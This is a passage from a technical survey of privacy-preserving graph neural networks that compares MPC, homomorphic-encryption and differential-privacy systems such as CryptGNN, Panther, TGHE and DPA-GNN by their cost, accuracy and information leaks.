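One proposal replaces the dealer with a protected module next to the graphics card in each server. The two modules share a secret key, so they can generate the same masks and comparison keys locally and send almost nothing over the network. Its performance model estimates that a BERT-Base query takes 3.8 seconds with protection against a malicious server. The company must trust the hardware instead of a dealer, because the modules hold the masks and could recover the inputs.

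## Graph networks on hidden graphs

SlimDTA represents a drug as a line of text, which avoids a difficulty specific to graphs. In a graph neural network, the edges determine which data the computer reads. To update node 4, it fetches the vectors of that node's neighbours. If those are nodes 1 and 7, anyone watching learns that node 4 is connected to both, even when all the vectors are secret-shared. A secure system therefore has to hide which entries the servers read and write (the access pattern) as well as the values.

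Several recent systems try to run graph networks on hidden graphs, and the faster ones reveal more about the graph than their descriptions suggest. These systems also process one graph at a time. A joint matching model would also compare every node in one graph with every node in the other. For two program graphs of 91 nodes, this takes thousands of times more multiplications than comparing two embeddings, but the amount of data the servers exchange grows much less.

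### Multiplying by zeros

The simplest way to hide the access pattern is to read all the data every time. The owner writes the edges as an adjacency matrix, which has a row and a column for every node and contains 1 where two nodes share an edge and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying this matrix by the matrix of node vectors gives each node the sum of its neighbours' vectors. The servers perform the same operations whatever the edges are, so they learn only the number of nodes.

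Most of this work is multiplication by zero. The earlier program graph, with 91 nodes and 137 edges, has an adjacency matrix of 8,281 entries, of which only 274 are 1 (two per edge, one for each direction). With vectors of 100 numbers, the servers perform 828,100 secret multiplications when 27,400 additions would be enough. Larger graphs are usually worse. With 20,000 nodes and 200,000 edges, only one entry in 2,000 is 1, and a single share of the matrix takes 3.2 GB.

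Beaver triples also work with whole matrices $A$, $B$ and $C=AB$ in place of single numbers, which reduces the data the servers send. The servers reveal the masked value of each entry of the matrices being multiplied only once, however many products the entry appears in. For the 91-node graph, they reveal 17,381 numbers instead of the 1.66 million that separate triples would require.

### Rotating the data in CryptGNN

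*CryptGNN* (Sen, Ma and Borcea, 2025) replaces the matrix with a secret-shared list of edges. A client wants to classify a private graph with a model whose weights belong to someone else, and any number of servers do the computation. For each edge, the servers must read the source node's vector and add it to the destination node without learning which nodes they are.

To read a vector, the servers pass the node vectors around in a ring. Each server rotates the rows by a random amount and adds the same amount to the secret row number. Suppose there are two servers and four nodes, numbered 0 to 3, and the source is node 1. The first server holds 3 and the second holds 2 as shares of this number, since $3+2=5$, or 1 modulo 4. The first server rotates the rows by 2 places and passes on $3+2=5$. The second rotates them by another 3 places and adds $2+3$, which gives 10, or 2 modulo 4. The rows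 have moved 5 places in total, which is the same as moving 1 place, so node 1's vector is now in position 2. The servers can read it there without knowing which row it started in.

The servers write a vector in a similar way. They place it in row 0 of an empty matrix, and each server rotates the matrix by its own share of the destination number. Together, these rotations move the vector to the right row. The servers then add the matrix to their running total without communicating.

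Rotation alone isn't enough, because a server that sees all the shares of the matrix could add them up and recognise the vectors. Each server therefore also adds random masks, which the client can help remove later because the step only adds vectors. Suppose a node's two neighbours have the values 5 and 6, and the masks are 40 and 13. The servers add 45 and 19 to get 64. The client knows the edges and generates the masks from the same random seeds as the servers, so it can work out in advance that the masks add up to 53. It sends the servers shares of 53, which they subtract to get shares of 11. The client doesn't need to know the values 5 and 6, so this also works in later layers, where the vectors depend on the secret weights.

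### What batching reveals

Moving all the node vectors for every edge would take far too much communication. One of the test datasets, FAUST, contains 3D scans of human bodies, with 6,890 nodes and 41,328 edges per graph. According to the cost formula of Sen and colleagues, each of three servers would send about 20 GB for one layer with three features per node. They divide the edges into 20 batches and rotate the data once per batch, which reduces this to 11 MB.

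The client keeps only the first source and the first destination in each batch secret, and publishes the other sources and destinations as differences from these. If three edges start at nodes 5, 5 and 9, the servers receive shares of 5 and the public differences 0, 0 and 4, so they can see that the first two edges start at the same node.

Sen and colleagues say the chance of reconstructing the graph is at most $N^{-2R}$ for $N$ nodes and $R$ batches, but that is only the chance of blindly guessing all the hidden starting points. The servers can do better. Suppose an undirected graph is sent in one batch. Every edge appears in both directions, so the servers can try all $N$ ways to line up the sources with the destinations and look for the one that makes the list symmetric. This would almost certainly reveal the whole graph, up to the numbering of its nodes. With 20 batches, the servers get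 20 pieces, each containing about 2,000 edges for a FAUST graph. The formula doesn't rule out fitting these pieces together, though how easily the servers could do so depends on the graph.

A client can avoid this leak by putting each edge in its own batch. For the 91-node program graph with 100 features, each of three servers would then send about 60 MB per layer, compared with 4.4 MB for 20 batches and 0.64 MB for the adjacency matrix. With 20 batches and 100 features, CryptGNN sends less data than the adjacency-matrix method only when the graph has more than about 1,800 nodes. The adjacency matrix is therefore the better choice for comparing small programs or molecules, provided the servers can get the triples it needs.

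### Reusing the masks

The second part of CryptGNN handles multiplication by the secret weights. The servers together prepare one set of triples for each client instead of relying on a dealer, then create new triples from that set without further communication.

In a linear layer, the weights are the same for every request, so the servers can keep the same $B$. To make a valid new triple, they replace each row of $A$ with a random combination of $A$'s rows and combine the rows of $C$ in the same way. For example, let $B$ be the column (3, 5) and let $A$ have the rows (1, 2) and (4, 1), so the entries of $C$ are 13 and 17. Twice the first row of $A$ plus the second is (6, 5). Its product with $B$ is 43, which equals the same combination of the entries of $C$, $2\times13+17$.

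The new masks are not independent of the old ones, and this appears to break the protection. Suppose $A$ contains a single number $a$, and two requests use the masks $2a$ and $3a$. The servers see $x_1-2a$ and $x_2-3a$. Three times the first minus twice the second is $3x_1-2x_2$, which contains no mask. If the client submits the same graph twice, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal and the servers learn the value exactly. Larger matrices have the same problem once the requests have used more rows of masks than $A$ contains.

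Sen and colleagues argue that changing the combination for each request prevents such leaks, but the servers choose the combinations and therefore know them. The protocol for multiplying individual numbers has the same weakness, because it also reuses its random values in later requests, with publicly known factors. Preparing new triples for every request would fix both problems. On FAUST, this would make each request about a third slower, because preparation took 7.5 seconds and the rest of the work took 24 seconds.

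### CryptGNN's speed

The CryptGNN experiments used a network with three message-passing layers to classify whole graphs. The secure version was as accurate as the ordinary one on FAUST and on two datasets of small protein graphs, ENZYMES and PROTEINS, which average 33 and 39 nodes per graph. With three servers simulated on one computer, CryptGNN took 22.3 seconds for a FAUST graph and about 75 seconds for an artificial graph with 20,000 nodes. On three small cloud machines in the same region, it took about 2.3 seconds for a protein graph.

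Sen and colleagues compared this with an adjacency-matrix version built on CrypTen, a general MPC library that relies on a trusted server:

| | Protein graphs, CryptGNN | Protein graphs, CrypTen | 20,000 nodes, CryptGNN | 20,000 nodes, CrypTen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client sends | 0.1 MB | 0.4 MB | 12 MB | 3,050 MB |
| Each server sends | 1.24 MB | 1.31 MB | 81.9 MB | 6,103 MB |
| Rounds | 120 | 128 | 122 | 130 |

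On the large graphs, CryptGNN sent 74 times less data, but on the protein graphs the difference was only 5%. Most of the communication rounds come from approximating non-linear functions, so handling edges better can't remove them. With a delay of 40 ms between servers, 120 rounds would take nearly 5 seconds even for the smallest graph.

CryptGNN's main advantage is its trust model. It needs no dealer, and it aims to protect the data as long as at least one server doesn't collude with the others. All servers must still be semi-honest.

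### Padding the list of neighbours

An earlier system, *SecGNN* (Wang, Zheng and Jia, 2022), stores a separate list of neighbours for each node. The length of a list would reveal how many neighbours the node has, so SecGNN pads every list with dummy entries to the length of the longest. This is safe but wasteful, because most nodes in real networks have few neighbours and a handful have many. In Cora, a citation network with 2,708 papers, one paper has 168 neighbours. Padding all lists to that length creates about 455,000 entries, of which only 10,858 are real.

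Sen and colleagues measured message passing on graphs of 2,000 nodes and found it about 1.5 times faster in CryptGNN than in SecGNN. The advantage grew as the gap between the largest and the average number of neighbours widened.

*Panther* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the padding by adding a random number of dummies to each list. On average, this removes half the dummies and leaves about 233,000 entries for Cora. The random lengths still reveal information, although Chen and colleagues claim they reveal nothing. For example, a node whose list has three entries has at most three neighbours. If the owner uploads the same graph several times with new padding, the shortest list for each node gives an increasingly good estimate of its number of neighbours.

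Panther also speeds up lookups by using four servers. Two of them rotate the table of node vectors by a shared random amount, mask it and send it to the other two. The receiving servers recover only the rotated position, read the entry there and return new shares of it. This avoids the delay in SecGNN's three-server protocol, where servers have to wait for one another in turn, but Panther still sends the whole table for every lookup. One lookup in Cora's full feature table transfers 121 MB.

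Chen and colleagues compared Panther with their own implementation of SecGNN. The task was to classify nodes in three citation networks, over a simulated connection with a bandwidth of 400 megabits per second and a delay of 40 ms:

| | Panther, hours | SecGNN, hours | Panther, GB | SecGNN, GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 2,708 nodes | 1.22 | 10.83 | 56 | 113 |
| CiteSeer, 3,327 nodes | 0.84 | 8.15 | 41 | 84 |
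| PubMed, 19,717 nodes | 3.83 | 10.85 | 427 | 826 |

Accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of the unprotected network's. At Google's on-demand prices, the Cora run would cost an estimated $5.61 with Panther and $16.64 with SecGNN.

The halved padding explains the halved data, but much of the saved time probably comes from a faster softmax. Over the slow connection, a single lookup in Cora was only about 10% faster in Panther than in SecGNN. Softmax took 0.7 seconds instead of 21.7 because Panther uses a different approximation. SecGNN might therefore become much faster with a better softmax, without changing how it hides edges.

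Panther's fourth server also makes collusion easier, because any two of the four can reconstruct all the data. CryptGNN is meant to withstand collusion among all but one of its servers, however many there are. Chen and colleagues suggest running Panther's four servers at different cloud providers, which would make collusion less likely but add delay.

### One circuit for many shapes

HE uses only one server, so there is no second server to collude with. But that server is efficient only when it can pack many inputs into the same ciphertexts and run one fixed sequence of operations on all of them. Graphs are hard to pack this way because their shapes differ. In *TGHE* (Le, Vu and colleagues, 2026), the client cuts out and trims a small neighbourhood around each node, which makes the shapes uniform enough to pack.

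The task is to detect fraud in DGraphFin, a financial network with 3.7 million nodes. A bank wants to check an account with a cloud provider's model. The bank keeps at most 10 of the account's neighbours and at most 5 further neighbours of each. If two neighbours share a further neighbour, the bank copies it so that the result is always a tree. The tree's shape can then be written as a list of counts. For example, if an account has two neighbours, which have three and one further neighbours, its tree has the shape (2; 3, 1) and seven nodes.

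Accounts with the same shape can share ciphertexts. For the shape (2; 3, 1), the bank encrypts seven ciphertexts, one for each position in the tree, and each holds the features of up to 128 accounts. Of 10,000 accounts, 64% matched one of the 50 chosen shapes exactly, and Le and colleagues made another 35% fit by dropping some neighbours and adding artificial ones. The server had to process the remaining 104 accounts one at a time. These accounts, about 1% of the total, used 71% of all rotations, because a rotation takes as long for one account as for 128.

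A second version removes most of the variety in shapes. The first layer only averages the further neighbours' features before applying the weights, so the bank can add up those features itself before encrypting. The shape then depends only on the number of direct neighbours, which is at most 10, and every account fits into a group.

| Method | Time for 10,000 accounts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One account at a time | 7,752 s | 79.7% |
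| 50 shapes | 576 s | 79.5% |
| Bank adds up further neighbours | 116 s | 79.6% |

The fastest version takes an average of 12 ms per account and is almost as accurate as processing accounts separately. But the original network, without encryption, reaches an AUC of 84.6%, which is five points higher. Le and colleagues attribute this gap to trimming the neighbourhoods and replacing the activation function with a polynomial. Making the graph suitable for HE therefore reduces accuracy far more than packing it does.

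TGHE doesn't hide the graph. The server sees the number of neighbours at each position, and the bank sends the type, direction and time of each transaction unencrypted. Only the account features and the result are secret. Le and colleagues list these leaks and suggest that the bank itself could compute the part that needs the transaction details.

The method would be poorly suited to hiding program graphs. The neighbourhoods of all 91 nodes would fit into one batch of 128, but only if the owner padded them to the same shape. Without padding, the server would see how many neighbours each block of code has.

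### Pruning without looking

*DESIGN* (Zhao, Attalla and colleagues, 2025) encrypts the adjacency matrix too and tries to save time by removing unimportant nodes. The server adds up each row of the encrypted matrix to count a node's neighbours, then compares the count with several thresholds. The comparisons need high-degree polynomials, as in face matching. They produce encrypted masks with values of roughly 1 for nodes to keep and 0 for nodes to remove, and the server multiplies the features and edges by these masks. It also uses a more accurate activation polynomial for nodes with more neighbours.

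It's hard to see how this could save any work. The server can't read the masks, so it can't identify the nodes it has removed and has to keep processing their zeros. For three levels of importance, the formula given by Zhao and colleagues multiplies the results of three polynomial activation functions by the masks and adds them up. The server has to evaluate all three for every node, which takes longer than using the most accurate one throughout. Skipping the removed nodes would save time, but it would require revealing to the server which nodes have few neighbours.

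Zhao and colleagues nevertheless report that DESIGN is 1.7 to 2.4 times as fast as a basic homomorphic encryption implementation. On Cora it took 806 seconds and classified 74% of nodes correctly, compared with 84% without encryption. On CiteSeer it took 1,760 seconds and classified 45% correctly, compared with 60% without encryption. These figures need independent confirmation because the discussion of running times describes what the results are "expected" to show, and one table labels the CiteSeer results as Yelp, another dataset.

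### Adding a second graph

CryptGNN, SecGNN, Panther, TGHE and DESIGN all classify nodes or single graphs. Extending CryptGNN to an encode-then-compare model would be easy. The servers would run the encoder on each graph and then add up the node vectors, and the addition requires no communication. If the embeddings have 100 coordinates, the dot product takes 100 more multiplications. If the owners run the encoder themselves, only these multiplications need protection.

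Jointly matching two 91-node graphs requires comparing 8,281 pairs of nodes. With 100-dimensional vectors, the dot products take 828,100 multiplications. The graph matching network then computes a weighted average of the other graph's nodes for each node, which takes another 828,100 multiplications in each direction. After the first matching step, the node vectors depend on both owners' private data, so the ordinary message passing also has to run on hidden edges.

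The table gives the multiplications for one such layer, using adjacency matrices for the edges. The last column assumes two servers with matrix triples and counts the 8-byte numbers each server has to send:

| Step | Multiplications | Numbers sent |
|---|---|---|
| Message passing in both graphs | 1,656,200 | 34,762 |
| Scores for all pairs | 828,100 | 18,200 |
| Weighted averages in both directions | 1,656,200 | 34,762 |
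| Total for one layer | 4,140,500 | 87,724 |
| Dot product of two embeddings, for comparison | 100 | 200 |

Scoring all the pairs takes 8,281 times as many multiplications as comparing two embeddings, but each server sends only 91 times as much data. Each server sends about 0.7 MB for the multiplications in the whole layer, similar to what SlimDTA sends for one drug.

Softmax adds 16,380 comparisons to find the maxima, 16,562 exponentials and 182 divisions. With function secret sharing, the comparisons require another 0.66 MB from each server during scoring, plus about 16 MB of keys prepared in advance. The exponentials would probably need a few more megabytes. This takes much more computation and communication than a dot product, but two servers with a fast connection could probably finish in seconds. Hou and colleagues' objection that MPC requires an extreme amount of computation is therefore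 too strong for graphs of this size, even when the model matches nodes jointly.

Other designs need fewer of these operations. SimGNN, another network for comparing graphs, sorts the pairwise scores into a histogram instead of applying softmax. With 16 bins, this takes 15 comparisons per score, or about 124,000 in total. But the histogram is built only once, after separate encoders have processed the graphs, so owners who have the encoder can still do all the message passing themselves. If the servers ran PPGM's matching step under MPC, its summaries would reduce the number of pairs from 8,281 to 1,456, because each graph's eight summaries would be paired with the other graph's 91 nodes.

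HE handles the multiplications well but not the softmax. All 8,281 pairs fit into a ciphertext with 16,384 slots. If the owners arrange their vectors suitably before encrypting, the server can compute all the scores with 100 ciphertext multiplications, one for each coordinate. The server must then approximate the exponentials and divisions with polynomials in every layer, and the extra depth would soon require bootstrapping.

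Comparing all pairs has one advantage for privacy, which is that the model reads every node of both graphs regardless of their edges, so the matching step has no access pattern to hide. Only the node counts remain visible, and the owners can hide these by padding both graphs to a fixed size. Padding the FFmpeg graphs to their maximum of 200 nodes would raise the number of pairs from 8,281 to 40,000.

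Large graphs take much more computation. Two FAUST scans have 47 million pairs of nodes, so with 100-dimensional vectors the scores alone take 4.7 billion multiplications per layer. Finding the maxima takes 95 million comparisons, which would require each server to send 3.8 GB and store about 95 GB of keys. The dot product of two 100-dimensional embeddings would still take 100 multiplications, however large the graphs.

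## Noise added inside a multiparty computation

The secure graph systems above hide a graph from the servers but return exact results. Servers that hold secret shares can also add DP noise before anyone sees the output. *Distributed Private Aggregation in Graph Neural Networks* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this for a graph whose nodes belong to different people. Its system, DPA-GNN, trains a network to classify nodes, not to score similarity. But its central step, which sums secret-shared vectors and adds noise to the result, would also work in a similarity encoder.

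Adding the noise last can greatly reduce the error, and this has been proved for two parties. DPA-GNN is also far more accurate than local DP in most of its experiments, but its privacy proof has gaps that probably explain part of the difference. For a score about only one pair of items, combining differential privacy with secure computation reduces the error several hundredfold, but the error is still too large.

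### What two parties can achieve without cryptography

Suppose two hospitals want to know how many patients they share. Each hospital writes its patient list as $n$ bits, one for every resident of the city, with a 1 for each patient. The inner product of the two lists is the number of shared patients, and the Hamming distance is the number of residents on exactly one list. Changing one person's bit changes either figure by at most 1.

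Without cryptography, each hospital can apply randomised response to its own bits and send the noisy bits to the other. With 10,000 residents and $\varepsilon=1$, the error in the receiving hospital's estimate of the Hamming distance has a standard deviation of about 96. If the hospitals instead compute the distance under MPC and add Laplace noise once, the standard deviation is 1.4, however many residents there are.

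McGregor, Mironov and colleagues (2011), in *The Limits of Two-Party Differential Privacy*, proved that a cleverer exchange of messages can't close most of this gap. Let the two lists $x$ and $y$ be random, and let a protocol protect every bit of each list from the other party at $\varepsilon$. Then, for any $\gamma>0$, with probability at least $1-\gamma$,

$$|\text{output}-x\cdot y|\;\ge\; c\cdot\frac{\gamma}{e^{\varepsilon}}\cdot\frac{\sqrt n}{\log n},$$

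where $c$ is a constant. Randomised response has an error of order $\sqrt n/\varepsilon$, so for a fixed small epsilon it is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

The proof first bounds what the messages reveal about each bit of $x$. At $\varepsilon=1$, someone who has read every message and knows all the other bits can favor one value of the remaining bit by odds of at most 2.7 to 1. The two lists also stay independent of each other once the messages are fixed, so the inner product is a sum of many uncertain terms, which typically varies by about $\sqrt n$. McGregor and colleagues make this precise by showing that when the inner product is divided by a number of order $\sqrt n/\log n$, the remainder is almost uniformly random. Nobody can therefore estimate the inner product with error much smaller than $\sqrt n/\log n$.

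The limit does not apply to MPC because the theorem covers only protocols that must protect against even adversaries who can break the cryptography. It also does not apply when there is a trusted dealer or a third server, since the theorem covers only two parties with no outside help.

The result for inner products and Hamming distance also holds for $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP if $\delta$ is well below $1/n$. McGregor and colleagues constructed a function for which the error must grow in proportion to $n$, but only for $\delta=0$. They claimed this for positive $\delta$ too in the 2010 conference version, but withdrew the claim after Anindya De found a counterexample to a key lemma.

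Later papers examine which cryptographic tools the parties need. *On the Complexity of Two-Party Differential Privacy* (Haitner and colleagues, 2021) confirms that the gap disappears if the guarantee only has to hold against adversaries with limited computing power. *Separating Key Agreement and Computational Differential Privacy* shows that a method for agreeing on a secret key isn't enough if the protocol uses it as a black box. The hospitals need something stronger, such as the oblivious transfer that some secure comparisons use.

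### Adding up neighbours on shares

In DPA-GNN, every node is a user who knows their own features, label and neighbours. An untrusted server trains a classifier on the whole graph, and three additional parties help with the computation. All of them are semi-honest.

Jia and colleagues have users send their vectors to their neighbours through the three parties. This avoids the more obvious design, which would secret-share the adjacency matrix and multiply it by the node vectors under MPC. Suppose user 4's neighbours are users 1 and 7, who hold the values 5 and 6. User 1 splits 5 into 200 and 61, modulo 256, and sends the shares to parties A and B with the label "4". User 7 splits 6 into 90 and 172 and sends them to B and C with the same label. Each party adds up everything labelled "4", so A has 200, B has 151 and C has 172. These add up to 523, which is 11 modulo 256. The parties compute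 their shares without using Beaver triples or communicating with each other.

Each party then adds Gaussian noise with a third of the required variance to its share and sends the result to user 4, who recovers 11 plus the full noise. User 4 divides this by the number of messages and passes it on in the next layer. The protocol handles labels in the same way.

The parties can read the "4" on each message, so if they knew that user 1 sent it, they would learn of an edge between users 1 and 4. Jia and colleagues therefore assume an anonymous channel that shuffles the messages. The number of messages labelled "4" also reveals how many neighbours user 4 has. To hide this, each user adds a random number of dummy messages that contain only zeros, and the sender of each message picks two of the three parties at random so that no party sees every message.

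### Where the budget goes

If every training step sums the neighbours' vectors again, each sum uses up some of the privacy budget. Jia and colleagues give the example of a network with three layers and 200 passes over the data (epochs), which splits the budget $3\times200=600$ ways. At a total epsilon of 4, each sum gets 0.0067 and needs 600 times as much noise as a single release would. The exact composition rule for Gaussian noise requires only $\sqrt{600}\approx24$ times as much, which is still far too much.

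DPA-GNN therefore does all the summing before training begins. It uses a simplified graph network with no learned weights between the layers, stores the final vectors and trains an ordinary classifier on them. The 200 training epochs are then post-processing, which uses no additional privacy budget.

What remains is one budget each for edges, features and labels. The edge budget depends on the dummies and on how many parties receive each message. For $t$ of $m$ parties and a dummy parameter $r$, it is

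$$\varepsilon_e=\ln\max\left\{\frac{1}{1-r},\;\frac{1}{1-t/m}+1-r\right\}.$$

With $r=0.5$, $t=2$ and $m=3$, the two terms are 2 and 3.5, so $\varepsilon_e=\ln3.5\approx1.25$. In the better of the two settings that Jia and colleagues tested, features get 5% of the total and labels get the rest:

| Total epsilon | Edges | Features | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 2.55 |
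| 10 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 8.25 |

The noise also depends on $D$, the largest number of neighbours a user may keep. A user's vector can enter $D+1$ sums and change each by up to $\sqrt2$, so Jia and colleagues use a sensitivity of $\sqrt{2(D+1)}$. This is right for labels and word counts, but if features can be negative, each sum can change by 2 and the bound should be $\sqrt2$ times larger. With $D=5$ and a total epsilon of 4, the noise on each feature has a standard deviation of 84, although no sum of five unit-length vectors can exceed 5 in any coordinate. The noise on the label counts, which are also at most 5, has a standard deviation of 6.6. At a total epsilon of 2, this rises to 26.

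### Gaps in the guarantee

Jia and colleagues add noise only in the first layer and treat all later layers as post-processing. But every later layer uses the private edges again to decide where the vectors go, which post-processing must not do. Suppose users 1 and 2 each have user 3 as their only neighbour. From the second layer on, both receive exactly the same vector, so their final vectors are identical to the last digit. The server sees these final vectors. On the citation network Cora each has 1,433 noisy numbers, so two identical ones practically never occur by chance, and the server learns that the two users have the same neighbour. If one edge were different, the vectors would not match. The system therefore doesn't provide edge-level DP at the stated budget. (If users also counted themselves as neighbours, two connected users with no other neighbours would give themselves away in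 the same manner.)

GAP, an earlier method for graphs held by a trusted curator, handles this correctly for edges. *PriDyG* (2026), which builds on GAP, explains that GAP adds Gaussian noise in every layer and counts each layer's privacy loss toward the total. DPA-GNN passes labels through eight layers on Cora, so protecting each layer would take about $\sqrt8\approx2.8$ times as much noise for the same label budget.

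Another problem with the node-level total is that it includes the edge budget of 1.25 only once. A user with five neighbours sends messages with five different labels and so affects five of the counts that the parties see. By simple addition, hiding that user's contribution to the counts requires a budget of $5\times1.25\approx6.3$, already more than the entire stated budget of 4.

### Accuracy against local DP

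Jia and colleagues compared DPA-GNN with three local-DP methods, called Solitude, LPGNN and RGNN. None of these protects features, labels and edges at once, so they added randomised response for whatever was missing. The table shows the percentage of nodes classified correctly, with the best of the three baselines in each case:

| | DPA-GNN, ε = 2 | Best baseline, ε = 2 | DPA-GNN, ε = 4 | Best baseline, ε = 4 | DPA-GNN, ε = 10 | Best baseline, ε = 10 |
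|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 27.1 | 29.5 | 66.8 | 30.3 | 78.4 | 62.8 |
| CiteSeer | 24.9 | 20.7 | 44.8 | 20.7 | 60.5 | 40.8 |
| LastFM | 41.6 | 19.8 | 80.3 | 20.3 | 83.8 | 57.2 |
| Facebook | 54.8 | 30.4 | 81.1 | 30.9 | 86.1 | 72.0 |
| Amazon | 46.2 | 35.8 | 82.6 | 37.1 | 85.9 | 73.2 |

At an epsilon of 4, DPA-GNN far outperforms the baselines on every dataset. On Cora, the baselines do no better than always guessing the most common class, which makes up about 30% of the nodes. At an epsilon of 2, DPA-GNN does no better than that either, because the label noise is several times larger than any label count.

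DPA-GNN's lead over local DP comes mainly from how it handles edges. The local DP baselines have to use randomised response on edges, which fills a sparse graph with false connections, while DPA-GNN sends real vectors along real edges. When only features and labels were private, DPA-GNN did about as well as local DP.

Its guarantee is also weakest here. The features are almost pure noise at an epsilon of 4, and raising their share of the budget from 5% to 20% lowered accuracy on Cora from 66.8% to 56.2%, so the classifier probably learns little from them. Each later layer averages the same noisy vectors over the true edges, which gives nearby nodes similar vectors, and connected nodes in these graphs often belong to the same class. If the classifier relies on that similarity, part of its accuracy comes from the edge information that the later layers leak.

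The comparison with centralised methods also raises doubts. Jia and colleagues expected DPA-GNN to lose to four methods that rely on a trusted curator, but it matched or beat them. Xiang, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Preserving Node-level Privacy in Graph Neural Networks*, give a reason to be suspicious of such results. They consider systems that release a private vector for every node and then classify the nodes from these vectors. If there are $C$ classes and the classifier predicts a given class as often as it really occurs, the share of those predictions that are correct is at most

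$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+\delta(C-1)}{C-1+e^{\varepsilon}} .$$

The reasoning is similar to that for the bound on match rates, because the vector that identifies a node's class also reveals something about that node. With 12 classes and $\varepsilon=2$, the limit on accuracy is about 40%, but DPA-GNN reports 91.2% at that epsilon on Reddit, which has 12 classes in these experiments.

The two papers use different measures, precision and accuracy, and define a node's record differently. Xiang and colleagues' limit applies if replacing a node can change everything that goes into its vector. In DPA-GNN, a user's neighbours keep sending their vectors whatever the user does, so the result may reveal the user's class through the neighbours without violating the privacy definition.

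### Communication and running time

On the Reddit graph, which has 140,667 nodes, each DPA-GNN user sends 4.9 MB, compared with 22 KB without privacy. Each of the three parties sends 1.35 GB to the server. Jia and colleagues estimate that multiplying by a secret-shared adjacency matrix would require each party to send 500,000 GB, about 370,000 times as much.

Most of that saving comes from exchanging the adjacency matrix less often, not from replacing products with sums. A single masked copy of the matrix takes 317 GB, and the estimate assumes that the parties exchange it again for 8 layers in each of 200 epochs. Separating the summing from the training would save a factor of 200 with either method. The matrix never changes, so the parties could also mask it once and reuse it in all 8 layers. The sums account for the remaining factor of about 230.

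Jia and colleagues timed only a simplified version of the protocol, with one party and no secret sharing, dummies or noise. It took 3.2 seconds on Cora, compared with 2.7 for an ordinary graph network, and about an hour on Reddit, compared with under two minutes. In a real deployment, users would also have to stay online to receive and resend their vectors in each layer.

### Noise that nobody knows

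In DPA-GNN, each party knows the noise it added. A party that also learns the noisy sum, for example from the user who receives it, can subtract its own noise and remove a third of the variance. The standard deviation then falls by 18%, which raises the epsilon for features and labels by a factor of about 1.22. Two colluding parties can remove two thirds of the variance, which raises epsilon by a factor of 1.73. To guard against this, each party could add noise with the full variance, but users would then receive three times the necessary variance.

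With the default settings, two colluding parties can read some values without any noise. Each value has only two shares, and for a third of the messages, both shares go to those two parties. They can find matching shares by checking which pairs add up to a plausible vector. Jia and colleagues recommend using more shares if parties might collude.

A dishonest party could also add no noise, or so much that the result becomes useless. Fu and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Secure Sampling Protocols for Differential Privacy*, added a statistical test to detect false noise. They found that letting each party draw its own noise is by far the most efficient method if everyone is semi-honest, and that protecting against cheating adds substantial overhead.

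The alternative is to generate the noise under MPC, so that no party knows it. Many systems draw a secret random number, turn it into a standard Laplace or Gaussian value, and multiply it by the scale DP requires. In *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (Fu and Wang, 2026), this took about 19 seconds for one Laplace value and 61 seconds for one Gaussian value, on a connection with up to 100 ms of delay. The slow part is using secret shares to approximate functions such as the logarithm.

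This method is also insecure. MPC systems usually store numbers as whole multiples of a small step, say 0.01. If the scale is 3, the noise is always a multiple of 0.03. Suppose the true score is 0.70 for one dataset and 0.71 for a neighbouring one, and the servers release 0.79. The second dataset would require noise of 0.08, which isn't a multiple of 0.03, so the output reveals with certainty that the first was used. A smaller epsilon makes the leak worse because it requires a larger scale, which leaves wider gaps between the possible values. Fu and Wang simulated attacks on two published systems, one for private statistics and one for federated learning, and identified the right dataset almost every time once the scale was at least 2.

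To avoid the gaps, the servers can draw a whole number of steps directly. One way uses the fact that the binary digits of a geometric random number are independent. If the noise has a scale of $q$ steps, the digit worth $2^i$ is 1 with probability

$$\frac{e^{-2^i/q}}{1+e^{-2^i/q}} .$$

For $q=4$, the binary digits worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 equal 1 with probability 0.44, 0.38, 0.27 and 0.12, respectively. If the servers draw these digits in secret and get 1, 0, 1 and 0, the number is 1 + 4 = 5. Further secret random bits give the number a sign and correct the probability of zero, producing Laplace noise that can land on any step.

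Earlier programs tossed the coins one after another, which required many rounds of messages, but Fu and Wang toss them all in parallel. In batches of 1,024 values, their method was up to 1,300 times faster than the insecure method for Laplace noise and up to 550 times faster for Gaussian noise. A service that adds noise to one score at a time may gain less. DPA-GNN needs 3.9 million noise values for Cora and 86 million for Reddit, so it is understandable that it lets the parties draw their own.

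### From classifying nodes to scoring pairs

Summing before adding noise is easiest to apply in the encoder. Suppose the 91 nodes of a graph with 137 edges belong to different people, and a one-layer encoder sums each node's neighbours and then sums the results over all nodes. The node vectors have unit length and 100 coordinates, and the encoder must satisfy edge-level DP at $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$. Adding separate noise for each node puts noise of length about 500 in the final embedding. If the servers instead compute the whole embedding on shares and add noise once, the noise has length about 75. The embedding can be up to 274 long, so if the node vectors point in similar directions, it can exceed the noise in the second case but not in the first. Someone who owns the whole graph can compute the embedding and add noise once on their own machine, without MPC.

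Deeper encoders are harder to protect because their sensitivity is hard to bound. If every node has up to 10 neighbours, changing one node's features affects up to 10 nodes after one layer, 100 after two and 1,000 after three, and the learned weights can enlarge the change at each layer.

The final cosine step also has high worst-case sensitivity. Suppose changing one edge can move an embedding by at most 2. This changes the cosine by at most about 0.01 if the embedding has length 200, but it can reverse the direction of an embedding of length 1 and move the cosine from 1 to −1. Noise on the score has to cover the worst case, so it must be set for a sensitivity of 2 on every graph, including those where an edge hardly affects the score.

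GAP limits the sensitivity by rescaling every node vector to length 1 before each layer. An undirected edge then adds one unit-length vector to each of two sums, so the sensitivity is always $\sqrt2$. *Convergent Privacy Framework for Multi-layer GNNs through Contractive Message Passing* (2025) notes that GAP also uses a pre-trained encoder to reduce the vectors' dimension before summing them, which makes the noise less harmful. *Towards Personalized Differentially Private Learning for Decentralized Local Graphs* (2026) points out that GAP needs a trusted data collector, but servers running MPC could take over that role. They could open each layer's noisy sums and rescale them in the clear.

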